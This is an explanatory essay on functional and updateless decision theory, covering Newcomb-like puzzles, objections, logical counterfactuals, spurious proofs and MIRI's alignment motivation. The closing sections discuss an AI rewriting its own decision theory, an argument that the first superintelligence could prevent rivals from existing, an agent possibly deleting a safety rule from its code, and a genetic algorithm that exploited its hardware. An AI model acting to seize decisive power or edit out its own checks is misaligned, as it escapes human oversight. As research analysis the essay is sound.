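In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, CDT and EDT both fail. You are dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take you to the city if you will pay her $1,000 from a cash machine when you get there. She can't enforce the deal, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether you are lying. Once you are in the city, paying neither causes anything good nor is evidence of anything good, so CDT and EDT agents keep the money. They can foresee this in the desert, so they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver almost always leaves them there. FDT agents pay. If death costs $1,000,000 and the driver errs 1% of the time in either direction, they lose $10,990 on average, while agents who don't pay lose $990,000.

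The transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which the computer scientist Gary Drescher devised, has the same structure. Both boxes are see-through, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B only if she predicts that you will leave the $1,000 in box A when you see both boxes full. You see both full. An FDT agent sets F(full) and compares:

- F(full) = one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
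- F(full) = two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An agent that finds box B empty takes both boxes and gets $1,000, which accounts for the smaller terms. The FDT agent leaves the visible $1,000 behind even when it can see that the million is already in box B. Most philosophers think this is a mistake, yet many people think the hitchhiker should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the framing explains the difference, since a hitchhiker who refused to pay would be betraying someone who saved their life.

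### Should we judge the act or the disposition?

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a journal and asked for major revisions. The journal rejected the paper, and he later published his objections as *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). In one of his examples, someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible, and the victim will never be in such a position again. FDT recommends refusing, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, because the victim is *already* being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. He thinks how someone got into a situation is generally irrelevant to what they should do in it.

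In a similar case from Yudkowsky and Soares, a blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret, costing the victim $1,000,000, unless the victim pays $1,000. She starts it only if she expects payment. Someone who would pay always gets blackmailed and loses $1,000. If she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of those who would refuse, refusing costs $900 on average, so an FDT agent refuses. If she is wrong about 0.11% of them, refusing costs $1,100 on average, so the agent pays. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a rational agent should act as it would have committed to act beforehand, and that a theory can't be right if its followers should, by its own standards, stop using it.

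Schwarz does not dispute that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. He prefers to test agents by putting them in the same situation, however it came about, and seeing which does better. In that test, the CDT agent loses $1 and the FDT agent is ruined. He also admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts. The two sides still disagree about what a theory of rational choice should evaluate.

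Schwarz also raises a case called Procreation. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man might well never have existed, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends that he have children. This is harder to defend than refusing blackmail, since nobody is predicting the man, and he gives up a good life for the sake of a decision his father made long ago. One reader answered that the story needs an endless line of ancestors who all faced the same choice. Schwarz replied that he needs only a significant probability that the father reasoned the same way, and that he can't see even a statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here.

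Schwarz also doubts that building agents that resist blackmail requires FDT, since one could instead build a CDT agent that cares about different things. An agent with enough pride would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than submit, and an agent that cares as much about its twin's prison sentence as about its own will cooperate. Such agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks situations like that practically never arise.

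### Bomb

The best-known objection to FDT comes from the philosopher William MacAskill. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) describes two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you choose that box. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that you would take Right. She left a note saying she had predicted Right. Her failure rate is one in a trillion trillion. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever predict you again.

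FDT recommends taking Left. If burning to death is as bad for you as losing D dollars, a policy of taking Left costs D/10²⁴ on average and one of taking Right costs $100, so Left is better as long as D is below 10²⁶. But you can see the bomb, so you know that taking Left will kill you. MacAskill proposes that when you are certain what state the world is in and what each act would bring you, you should take the act that brings you the most. He calls this principle Guaranteed Payoffs and thinks any plausible theory must satisfy it, but FDT does not.

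Demski replies that the agent in this case is like a gambler who made an excellent bet and lost. The odds are a trillion trillion to one that an agent that takes Left does better than one that takes Right, and the example describes the rare exception. An editor of *Cheating Death in Damascus* compared the objection to calling air crash victims foolish for boarding the plane. Defenders also point out that Guaranteed Payoffs forbids the hitchhiker to pay, since nothing is uncertain once the hitchhiker is in the city.

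The comparison with gambling is fair, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the person in front of the bomb can still take Right, while a gambler who has lost can no longer take back the bet.

Another participant in that discussion noticed that Bomb is also ambiguous, because MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated chooser saw. If it saw no bomb, the prediction didn't depend on what you do when you see one, and an updateless agent takes Right like anyone else. If it did see a bomb, you can't tell whether you are the simulation. Someone who cares only about *this* self would still take Right, because the choice makes no difference to a simulation that is about to end, while a real person who takes Left would die. UDT rules out caring in this way, since its utility function can't mark one copy as "me". The participant concluded that this version of the argument is an objection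 to UDT as a theory for human beings, who plausibly do care in this way, but not to using it for an AI whose designers leave such values out.

### When do two things compute the same function?

MacAskill also argues that FDT doesn't deliver the result that motivated it, one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, because most ways of predicting people involve nothing like running their decision procedure. For example, if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, the predictor might only ask where you were born. On the most natural reading, FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. But the intuition in favour of one-boxing doesn't seem to depend on how the predictor makes the prediction.

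Demski has some sympathy with this, and would like an account of the dependence under which FDT takes one box more often. Other defenders accept the result, saying that if the predictor goes by nationality, your choice has no bearing on what is in the box and you should take the extra $1,000. This brings them close to Neal, whose 2026 defence of CDT recommends taking two boxes when the predictor exploits statistical patterns and one when it simulates the chooser's thoughts. On that reading, FDT and Neal's version of CDT agree about most forms of Newcomb's problem, though for different reasons. They still disagree about other cases, such as voting. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine ten people who will each receive $1,000,000 if all ten pay $1,000 to vote. A group of FDT agents will vote because each knows that the others reason the same way. Neal argues that it is rational not to vote in a large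 election if your aims are purely selfish, as these puzzles usually assume.

A related objection is that there is no sharp line between a predictor and a lesion. Suppose a physical trait leads people to take one box and also mechanically causes that box to be filled. FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose that somebody looks at the trait and fills the box accordingly, and that this person gradually becomes more sophisticated. At some point, a tiny change will flip FDT's advice. Defenders have a good reply, which is that this happens under every decision theory. If one hotel slowly raises its price, at some point a one-penny increase should make you switch to another. Some defenders also deny that adding the person changes anything, since the trait still doesn't depend on the decision.

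MacAskill's deepest objection is that there may be no fact about whether two machines compute the same function. Suppose a foreign calculator is identical to ours except that it shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. If the foreigners use the sign as we do, their calculator computes the negative of each sum. If they use it to mark positive numbers, it computes the same function as ours in a different notation. Nothing in the machine itself determines which description is correct. If there is no fact about which function a machine computes, there is also no fact about whether a predictor's simulation computes yours, and FDT's advice depends on an arbitrary choice of interpretation. Using a looser standard doesn't help. Under most existing accounts, a physical process runs many algorithms at once, so some part of the American economy might happen to mirror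 your decision function, and you would have to consider its changes too when deciding.

One reply is that we only need a translation between the two outputs. If your simulation answers in French, "une boîte" still corresponds to "one box", and we can use the payoffs in the problem to tell which correspondence matters. This deals with the calculators but not the economy. Demski concedes that a satisfactory account must exclude such accidental matches and that nobody has one. He adds that anyone who thinks suffering depends on what a brain computes needs facts of this kind anyway, which gives those people a reason to look for an account.

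### Does FDT get the most utility?

The main argument for FDT is that its followers get more of what they want. Yudkowsky and Soares restrict this claim to "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does in the problem at hand. But they can't yet define fairness precisely. If someone punishes anybody who acts as a particular FDT agent would, for example, the penalty depends only on behaviour, yet that agent always loses. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog imagines a government that tortures believers in FDT, the kind of example the restriction is meant to exclude.

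Schwarz points out that causal theorists can also appeal to fairness by calling Newcomb's problem itself unfair, because the payout depends on what is in the opaque box, which the chooser can't control. Each theory then wins when judged by its own account of what would happen if things were different.

MacAskill finds that the FDT paper uses several measures of success, including lifetime utility, the average over repeated trials and utility in worlds the agent isn't in. He suggests that the paper confuses a criterion of rightness with a decision procedure. In chess, for example, the criterion of winning is checkmate, but a player does better by following rules such as not bringing the queen out early. CDT and EDT are criteria for judging acts, so FDT isn't a rival to them if it is a procedure for agents to follow. MacAskill would use CDT to judge everything, including dispositions. It can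 then be right to defect in a prisoner's dilemma and also right to be a person who cooperates, provided that others respond to what kind of person one is.

Demski's answer is that the intended measure is expected utility by the prior that defines the problem. MacAskill objects that this measure would absurdly favour an avocado sandwich if your prior was that you prefer avocado to hummus, even after you had tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. But the best policy by that prior is to eat whichever you turn out to like, so the measure favours hummus. Demski also observes that the measure is completely definite for one-player games in which every possible move and piece of information is laid out in advance. Such a game can include a predictor, as Bomb does, so this answers much of the charge of vagueness. By Demski's account, though, it doesn't cover games with several players or uncertainty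 about logical facts, and the logical cases are a major part of what FDT is for.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves also complained of vagueness in a podcast interview. She said the literature on timeless, updateless and functional decision theory lacks the precision and rigour of work on CDT and EDT, so it is hard to tell whether it contains a real competitor or only some intriguing ideas that might lead to one. *Cheating Death in Damascus* has since brought FDT into the academic literature, but the theory still lacks a general account of the dependence it relies on.

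The measure of success hasn't become clearer either. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that decision theorists often claim that one theory outperforms another without defining good performance. His examples include causal theorists as well as Levinstein and Soares, who stated without a formal argument that EDT is right about Newcomb's problem and Death in Damascus and that CDT is wrong. He measures a theory by how well a population would do on average if somebody made everyone in it follow that theory, for instance through education. He proposes a new "personal decision theory", in which agents choose the act that they estimate would bring the most to them in particular, and shows that under certain assumptions it is the best theory by this measure. The result depends on the measure, as Sjölander intends, so it doesn't show that someone who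 would rather judge single acts, or judge policies by a prior, is mistaken.

### Commitment instead of rational choice

A 2026 proposal tries to settle the dispute by treating FDT and UDT as theories of commitment. It applies the argument from self-modification to people, who can't rewrite their code but might adopt one general commitment now, to always do what it would have been good to have committed themselves to doing. Updateless decision theory then becomes the study of what this commitment covers. Someone who has made it takes Left in Bomb to honor the commitment their past self made, and can agree with MacAskill that the act is irrational. Whether people could keep such a commitment when their lives are at stake is a question for psychology.

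This proposal fits the views of Schwarz and MacAskill, who never denied that being a certain kind of person can be beneficial. It also removes the need to say that one controls the past. But its advice differs slightly from FDT's, because a commitment can only influence predictions made after it. Yudkowsky and Soares note that a CDT agent that could rewrite itself would stop using CDT for future problems of this kind but keep using it for those already under way. If the predictor filled the boxes yesterday, an agent that cares only about consequences has no reason to adopt a commitment today that covers them. FDT still tells the agent to take one box. The proposal's defenders answer that hardly anyone has been predicting people closely enough for this difference to matter.

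## What is a logical counterfactual, and why is it hard to define?

A logical counterfactual is a statement of what would follow if a fixed computation returned an output that it does not in fact return. An FDT agent uses such statements to compare taking one box with taking two: it supposes that its decision function returns "one box", and then that it returns "two boxes". If the function is deterministic, its code and input allow only one output, just as arithmetic allows only one answer to 6288 + 1048, so at least one of these suppositions is mathematically impossible. Nobody has found a general way to tell which logical counterfactuals are true.

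Ordinary counterfactuals are easier because they start from something that could have happened. It didn't rain yesterday, but we can describe a world in which it did and work out how wet the streets would be. An impossible supposition describes no consistent world, and in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement. *Contaminated Worlds Theory* illustrates the problem by supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Taken literally, this implies that 6288 does not equal itself (by subtracting 1048 from both sides), and similar steps lead to the same conclusion for every other number. Alternatively, addition might work differently for a few numbers and normally for the rest. Arithmetic gives no reason to prefer either reading.

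Philosophers call such statements counterpossibles. On David Lewis's influential 1973 account, they are all trivially true. Critics have tried to improve on it ever since, and new systems still appear, such as the one in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026). But a logic of counterpossibles isn't enough for FDT. As *Contaminated Worlds Theory* points out, FDT also has to specify what else changes when a function's output changes.

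### An agent that searches for proofs

In *What a reduction of "could" could look like* (2010), the programmer Vladimir Slepnev suggested a way to avoid the problem. His agent, like Dai's, is a program inside a larger program, the world. In Slepnev's version, the world returns a utility, and the agent has the source code of both programs. The agent looks for proofs, up to a maximum length, of statements of the form "if the agent returns *a*, the world returns *u*", and then returns the *a* paired with the highest *u*. This became known as proof-based UDT.

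In Newcomb's problem, the world program calls the agent once to fill the box and once to calculate the payout. Short proofs show that one-boxing gives $1,000,000 and two-boxing gives $1,000, so the agent takes one box. The agent doesn't need to know in advance where its copies are, because proving what each action yields also identifies any disguised copies, as Soares and Fallenstein (2014) observe in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*.

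All but one of the conditionals the agent uses have a false "if" part. Slepnev argued that this does no harm. The agent acts on the conditional with the highest utility, which makes the "if" part of that conditional true. And if the agent proved that it would not take some act, it could also prove that this act leads to any utility, however high. It would then choose the act, contradicting its own proof. This can't happen if its axioms are sound, meaning that they prove only true statements.

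The argument assumes that the agent finds the proofs that make an option look good. An agent can go wrong if it first finds a proof that makes an option look bad.

### The five-and-ten problem

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that wants as much money as possible and must choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences like "if I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*". If it finds one in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Surprisingly, if it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the $5.

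Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose that P has a proof. The agent will eventually find it.
2. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent takes the $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true. It does not take the $10, so the second half has a false "if" part and is true as well.
4. So if P is provable, P is true. This reasoning relies only on the source code, so the agent's own axioms are enough to prove it.
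5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

The last step relies on Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, states it for Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ, where □φ is the arithmetical sentence expressing that φ has a proof in PA.

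PA can prove "if φ is provable, then φ" only for sentences φ that it can already prove outright. This is surprising, because it seems that PA should be able to prove this for any φ. If φ is a contradiction, Löb's theorem becomes Gödel's result that PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

The proof uses a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ". If ψ is provable, then PA proves "if ψ is provable, then φ". It also proves that ψ is provable, so it proves φ. PA can formalize this reasoning, so it proves □ψ → □φ. Together with the assumption □φ → φ, this gives □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ, so PA proves ψ. It therefore also proves that ψ is provable, and φ follows.

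In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proved a version of the theorem for programs with limited memory and speed.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheat a little in their example by having the agent treat the $10 as its default and look for reasons to take the $5. An agent that treats the two bills alike and tries short proofs first will take the $10, since the correct proof is very short. But the correct proof won't always be the shortest. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) considers a world that runs a long, complicated calculation before paying out the $10. A spurious proof can ignore the calculation that a correct proof has to follow, so a search that favours short proofs may find the spurious one first. If the calculation ended in a payout of $0 instead, the same spurious proof would lead the agent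 to take the $5, which would be the right choice even though the proof ignores the calculation.

Demski and Garrabrant do not predict that intelligent machines will choose $5 over $10. A person who knows they will take the $10 may also believe something absurd about the alternative, such as that they would have to be blind to take the $5. This does no harm, because they still see that the $5 is worse. The agent in the example has an absurd belief about the better option, so it never takes that option and never discovers its mistake. The belief is then true as a conditional, because its "if" part is false. More thought won't correct the mistake, because the proof is valid.

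### Playing chicken, and limiting the search

Vladimir Nesov proposed a fix for spurious proofs called "playing chicken with the universe". Before the agent compares its options, it checks whether its axioms prove that it won't take some act. If they do, it takes that act at once. Sound axioms therefore can't prove that the agent won't take an act, so no spurious proof can start from that claim.

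Slepnev showed how this works in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). His agent has an oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether a given statement is provable. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the agent's axioms proved that one-boxing gives $42. They also prove that one-boxing gives $1,000,000, so they would prove that the agent does not one-box. But then the agent would one-box immediately, and the axioms would have proved something false. They can therefore prove only the correct payoffs.

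Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, proved that for a simple class of agents, only a form of playing chicken is guaranteed to work. These agents take each act in turn and go through the possible utilities in a fixed order until they can prove that the act brings one of them. Only agents that begin with the highest possible utility, or an even higher imaginary one, are sure to choose well. They play chicken because, if one of them proved that an act brings an impossibly high utility, it would have proved that it won't take the act, and it would then take it.

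Benson-Tilsen objects that the patch makes the agent sabotage its own self-knowledge, and that the agent might delete the rule if it could edit its code. Slepnev's agent also relies on an oracle that can't exist, and it needs a provable payoff for every action, which it often won't have in games between different players. In that case his algorithm gives no usable choice.

The patch also doesn't help evaluate other programs. Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that always returns "Low", when "High" would earn 3, "Medium" 2 and "Low" 1. PA proves that the program never returns "Medium", so PA also proves that if it returned "Medium", it would earn 3. A search for the best provable outcome may therefore recommend "Medium". Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether it makes sense to ask what would happen if such a program, or a rock with "Low" written on it, chose something else.

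Limiting the length of proofs avoids the need for an oracle, but someone has to choose the limit. If it is too short, the agent may miss the correct proofs, and Slepnev couldn't specify in advance how the right length depends on the world. In *A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012), the agent first finds a proof about each act and records the length L of the longest. It then searches all proofs of up to about 10^L steps for one showing that it won't take some act. If it finds one, it takes that act. In simple problems a correct proof is never much longer than a spurious one, so this search would detect any spurious proof. The method fails when spurious proofs are exponentially shorter than correct ones.

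Even good proofs can leave the agent worse off. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, due to Slepnev, in which a person and a UDT agent each write down a number from 0 to 10. If the numbers total 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise, both receive nothing. The person writes 9, trusting the agent to predict it. The agent does, and writes 1, so it receives $1 while the person receives $9.

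### Conditionals and counterfactuals

The underlying mistake is to use a conditional in place of a counterfactual. Suppose you are in a dark room and don't remember whether you flipped the light switch. You can truly say, "If I flipped the switch, the bulb is dead." It doesn't follow that if you had flipped the switch, the bulb would have been dead. The conditional takes into account everything you know, including that the room is dark, whereas the counterfactual lets the light change with the switch. Similarly, "If I take the $10, I get $0" is true as a conditional for an agent that takes the $5, but the agent can't infer from it what it would have got by taking the $10.

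Scott Garrabrant conjectured that the length of proofs might separate the two. Very roughly, if it is much easier to prove that X implies Y than that X implies not-Y, then Y is what would really happen if X happened. This fits many cases, since a spurious proof is often longer because it must first establish what the agent actually does.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent with two possible acts. Act 2 pays $5. Act 1 pays $10 if PA is consistent and $0 if it isn't. The agent takes act 1 only if PA proves that act 1 pays $10. Since PA is consistent, act 1 would presumably have paid $10. But PA proves that if the agent takes act 1, it gets $0:

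- Suppose that the agent takes act 1 and gets $10. Then PA is consistent.
- The agent took act 1, so its search succeeded, and PA proves that act 1 pays $10.
- PA can also confirm that the search succeeded, so it proves that the agent takes act 1 and gets $10. It follows that PA proves its own consistency.
- By Gödel's theorem, PA is then inconsistent, which contradicts the first step.

The error is in the second step, which reasons backwards from the act to the search that caused it. That is legitimate for a conditional but not for a counterfactual, which should change only what comes after the act. In a variant where the agent's search has a length limit, the misleading conditional has a shorter proof than the sensible one, so favoring shorter proofs selects the wrong conditional. A revised conjecture in *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* also failed. *Counterfactual Induction*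 builds proof length into a system that gives definite answers about impossible worlds, but the counterexample gives reason to doubt that those answers will always be right.

### Uncertainty about mathematics

Real agents can't work out every consequence of what they know. An agent that hasn't yet calculated its own choice can be unsure of it, just as it can be unsure about a distant digit of pi. This is called logical uncertainty, and it seems to avoid the problem, because the agent can suppose that it takes the $10 without contradicting anything it believes.

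Logical induction, introduced by Garrabrant and colleagues in 2016, sets a standard for such beliefs. Levine describes it as a stock market in mathematical sentences. Each day, every sentence has a price that serves as its probability, while a slow process keeps proving new theorems. The market meets the standard if no trader who computes reasonably fast and risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits. For example, if the market kept pricing "this digit of pi is a 7" at 50% for one distant digit after another, a trader could keep profiting by betting against it. The price must therefore settle near 10%, unless there is a quick way to predict the digits.

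An agent with beliefs like these could rank its acts by conditional probability:

P(get $10 | take $10) = P(take $10 and get $10) / P(take $10)

If the agent is certain that it won't take the $10, the formula gives 0/0. If it is only nearly certain, the formula gives a number, but possibly an absurd one. A bet on what happens if the agent takes the $10 is called off when the agent takes the $5, so traders have almost no incentive to get the price right. In the discussion of *What a reduction of "could" could look like*, a commenter showed that beliefs can mislead an agent even when they are all true. Suppose act 1 pays 1000 and act 2 pays 5, but the agent is 99% sure of two statements, "if I take act 1, I get 1" and "if I take act 2, I get 5". It takes act 2 and gets 5. Both statements are true, the first only because the agent never took act 1.

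Uncertainty about hardware doesn't solve the problem either. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, an agent almost always takes the left path and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. Going right is then evidence of insanity, which would have many other bad consequences. So the agent goes left, even if the right path is better.

A more promising remedy is for the agent to occasionally try each action at random, at moments it can't predict, and learn from the results. It would then learn to take the $10. But random actions show what happens when the agent does something unexpectedly, which may differ from what happens when it does the same thing as a rule. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying to be a security guard, whose interviewer can read their source code. The applicant might gain from a single random theft, because the interviewer couldn't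 foresee it and might not think it worth punishing, but the interviewer wouldn't hire an applicant whose policy was to steal.

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* gives another reason for caution. An agent that uses logical induction may want to replace its own decision theory. As in poker, an agent can do better by acting the same way whether or not it is hiding something, which is again the argument for logical updatelessness.

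Löb's theorem also creates a different obstacle, which probabilities do remove. An agent that acts only on proof has trouble trusting a future version of itself, because it can't prove in general that whatever that version proves will be true. Stuart Armstrong observed that agents that reason with probabilities don't have this problem, and Demski and colleagues build on his observation. But this doesn't settle what the agents' counterfactuals should be.

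### Recent proposals

Yudkowsky and Soares considered whether FDT could avoid impossible suppositions. The agent could suppose that it runs a different function, which is possible, instead of supposing that its own function returns a different answer. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem has modelled the original function. To get the right result, the agent must also suppose that the predictor's model behaves like the new function, and this brings back the impossible supposition. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that the problem is narrower than it looks, since an FDT agent needs to know only what would change if its own output were different, not how to evaluate counterpossibles in general.

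*Operationalizing FDT*, which was online by March 2026, proposes a way to answer that question. It starts from a diagram whose arrows run between logical facts, for example from "my algorithm takes one box" to the predictor's forecast. To evaluate its options, the agent forgets everything it has observed downstream of its decision, cuts the arrows leading into the decision, and sets the decision to each option in turn. It has to forget those observations because logical effects, unlike physical ones, can come before the act. Parfit's hitchhiker, for instance, has to ignore the fact that he is already in the city.

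The post suggests finding the arrows from patterns of statistical independence, as researchers do for physical causes. This works only for facts the agent doesn't yet know, so the agent would have to return to an earlier state of ignorance. Alternatively, it could treat two facts as connected if their shortest proofs share steps. One commenter objected that this can't represent negative dependence, where one fact makes another less likely, because having a proof of one statement never makes another harder to prove. The recommended procedure still starts with an intuitive guess at the diagram, and the post acknowledges that a proper formalization would eliminate this step.

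*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) approaches the problem from machine learning. Each of its agents uses a "dependency distribution", which assigns probabilities to the ways in which the agents and their environment might be functionally related, so it doesn't assume that others will act the same whatever it does. This distribution determines what the agent should expect if it departs from its usual behaviour. These expectations are consistent, but how good they are depends on the distribution.

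Mathematicians have made clearer progress on Löb's theorem itself. Critch's bounded version relied on four assumptions about the proof system's efficiency. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves a weaker statement and shows that it can replace one of them. Levine reports that Duclaux and colleagues have formalized part of the field in the proof-checking language Lean, using software that writes many of the proofs. How long the proofs need to be in practice was still an open problem in September 2026.

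These results concern programs that cooperate once they can prove that the other player will. Such programs don't evaluate what would happen if they did something else, so they don't need logical counterfactuals. Faster automated provers can't settle what a logical counterfactual is, because we lack a definition, and there may be no single correct one. Demski and Garrabrant take seriously the idea that agents simply invent their counterfactuals, but think this leaves a mystery, because intelligent agents in the real world somehow make decisions in a way that works.

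### Where FDT gives an answer

Without a definition of logical counterfactuals, people who apply FDT have to rely on their own sense of what depends on what. The dependence is easy to judge between exact copies, as in the twin prisoner's dilemma, or when somebody specifies it, as in Soares and Fallenstein's example of an opponent who copies the agent's move 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise.

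Suppose two teams have separately written programs to play the prisoner's dilemma, and the programs have made the same choice in 80% of past games. With the payoffs given earlier for the twins, an EDT agent that expects this pattern to continue will cooperate, because 80% is above its threshold of 75%. An FDT agent needs to know how likely the programs would be to match if its own function returned something different. They might match because they reason in the same way, or because each team happened to prefer the same move. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent has full control over exact copies of itself and much less over similar programs, but nobody has worked out how quickly control should decrease as the programs become less similar. Two people who both accept FDT could therefore draw different diagrams of this game, and one would cooperate while the other defected.

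## Why did alignment researchers want a decision theory, and what did they assume about future agents?

The researchers who developed FDT mostly described their aim as being able to say what a good decision is before anyone had to trust a powerful AI to make one. The gaps in FDT would be fatal if they had meant it as finished software. Most of this work came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that began as the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky, Soares, Fallenstein, Demski and Garrabrant all worked there. Decision theory was part of a MIRI programme called "highly reliable agent design", in which researchers tried to describe reasoning and decision-making from first principles, for agents that are part of the world they reason about.

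### Saying what a good decision is

Soares and Fallenstein begin their argument with a hardware experiment from 2002. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell ran a genetic algorithm, a program that varies designs and keeps the best ones, to produce a circuit that oscillates. It would have found an oscillator in a simulation, but on a real circuit board it turned the board's tracks into a makeshift radio that amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. An AI smarter than people will also meet situations that its programmers never imagined, so good test results don't justify high confidence in it on their own. Its builders also need to understand why its way of deciding should work in those situations.

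Soares and Fallenstein ask for a definition, a procedure that takes a description of an environment and an agent inside it and returns the best action available to that agent. No computer could run this procedure, but it would show that whoever wrote it understood the problem, and it would give designers of practical shortcuts something to approximate. The obvious procedure, which is to list the actions, calculate the expected utility of each and pick the highest, doesn't specify which actions are available or what would happen if a deterministic program did something it is not in fact going to do. Soares and Fallenstein set the first question aside. The second is the problem of logical counterfactuals.

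The argument is about how confident people can be in an AI system, and it doesn't imply that building a capable one requires such a definition. MIRI's researchers repeatedly pointed out that evolution produced human brains without one. The confidence a definition would provide also depends on how closely the real system follows it, which can't be determined from the definition alone.

Another reason Soares and Fallenstein chose decision theory was that they expected AIs to face Newcomb-like problems when dealing with the people around them. Programmers who know an AI's inner workings might predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them. A prisoner's dilemma between the AI and these programmers is then a Newcomb-like problem, even though nobody has copied the AI or can predict it perfectly.

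### Why not leave the problem to the AI?

One might expect an intelligent AI to notice and repair flaws in its decision theory. Yudkowsky gives this idea some support in the original TDT paper, where he argues that CDT and EDT agents able to rewrite themselves would choose to imitate a TDT agent "on a large class of problems". Soares and Fallenstein examine the problems outside that class.

These problems begin before the agent can rewrite itself. A CDT agent that will play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself will make itself cooperate if it can do so before the copying, because the copy will inherit the change. If it can rewrite itself only after the copying, each copy still has the original's preferences but treats the other's decision as fixed, so it doesn't change itself.

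This matters because anyone who holds an AI's original code can set up a problem that began before the AI rewrote itself. In a case called retro blackmail, an AI has grown rich on the stock market. An honest researcher has the AI's original source code and can predict the AI perfectly. The researcher could release a virus that would cost each of them $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million, but dislikes risk and will release it only if confident that the AI will pay. The AI knows all this and has one chance to rewrite itself before the researcher decides.

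Soares and Fallenstein think the agent should rewrite itself to refuse to pay. The researcher would foresee this from the original code and not release the virus. But a CDT agent reasons that the prediction depends on a copy of its old code, which its present choice cannot affect. If the copy would rewrite itself, there will be no blackmail whatever the agent does. If the copy would not, the blackmail will happen, and paying $100 million is better than losing $150 million. So the agent doesn't rewrite itself, and the researcher gets the money. An agent certain that the copy would not rewrite itself would even pay $49 million to stop somebody from improving it. Choosing whole policies doesn't solve the problem if the agent still judges each policy only by its physical effects.

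Yudkowsky uses the name "Son-of-CDT" for the agent that a CDT agent would turn itself into. In a 2018 exchange with the AI researcher Michael Cohen, he argued that a UDT or FDT agent could exploit it. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. A UDT agent could predictably refuse any offer below $9.99. A CDT agent would then offer $9.99, because a cent is better than nothing. It would also expect the UDT agent to refuse lower offers from any successor it built, so it would see no point in building one that held out for more.

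Cohen was more than 99% sure that an aligned superintelligence would turn out well even if it started with CDT. He argued that the first such AI could prevent any dangerous rival from ever existing, and that it would need this ability anyway for the outcome to count as a success. He also asked how a rival would decide which agents to treat as descendants of a CDT agent, given that some human has surely reasoned causally. Yudkowsky answered that Son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm that CDT agents would tend to build. Cohen replied that what they should build depends on which adversaries they expect. Cohen's first point is persuasive if one AI gets far ahead of all others, but it doesn't help if several powerful AIs appear at about the same time.

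Another way to delegate the problem is to have an AI work out which decision theory people would want if they had longer to think. Soares and Fallenstein consider this as a fallback, in case decision theory proves too hard or powerful AI arrives too soon. People would still have to trust the AI to make this choice well. Even settling for CDT would leave work to do, because nobody has fully specified it either. CDT treats the agent's action as a single node in a diagram, but a real action comes from many transistors. A model that ignores the transistors may not account for some choices taking more computation than others, which matters if the machine can overheat.

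Yudkowsky and Dai disagreed about how much philosophy to delegate to an AI. In 2012 Yudkowsky wrote that he distrusted any plan to have an AI answer a philosophical question that its builders couldn't answer themselves, because they wouldn't know which computation gives the right answer. Dai came to prefer an AI that can do philosophy well enough to find and fix flaws in its own decision theory. He doubted that human researchers could ever rule out a remaining flaw, since there is no formal definition of a flaw, and any definition might itself be flawed. He compared the problem to factoring a large number, where looking for a method is easier than trying to find the factors directly.

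### A blueprint, a cure for confusion, or a forecast

People have interpreted the research on UDT and FDT as a design for code to put into an AI, as an attempt to clarify what deciding is, and as a forecast of how self-improving agents would end up making decisions. These interpretations require different evidence, and the same authors did not endorse all three.

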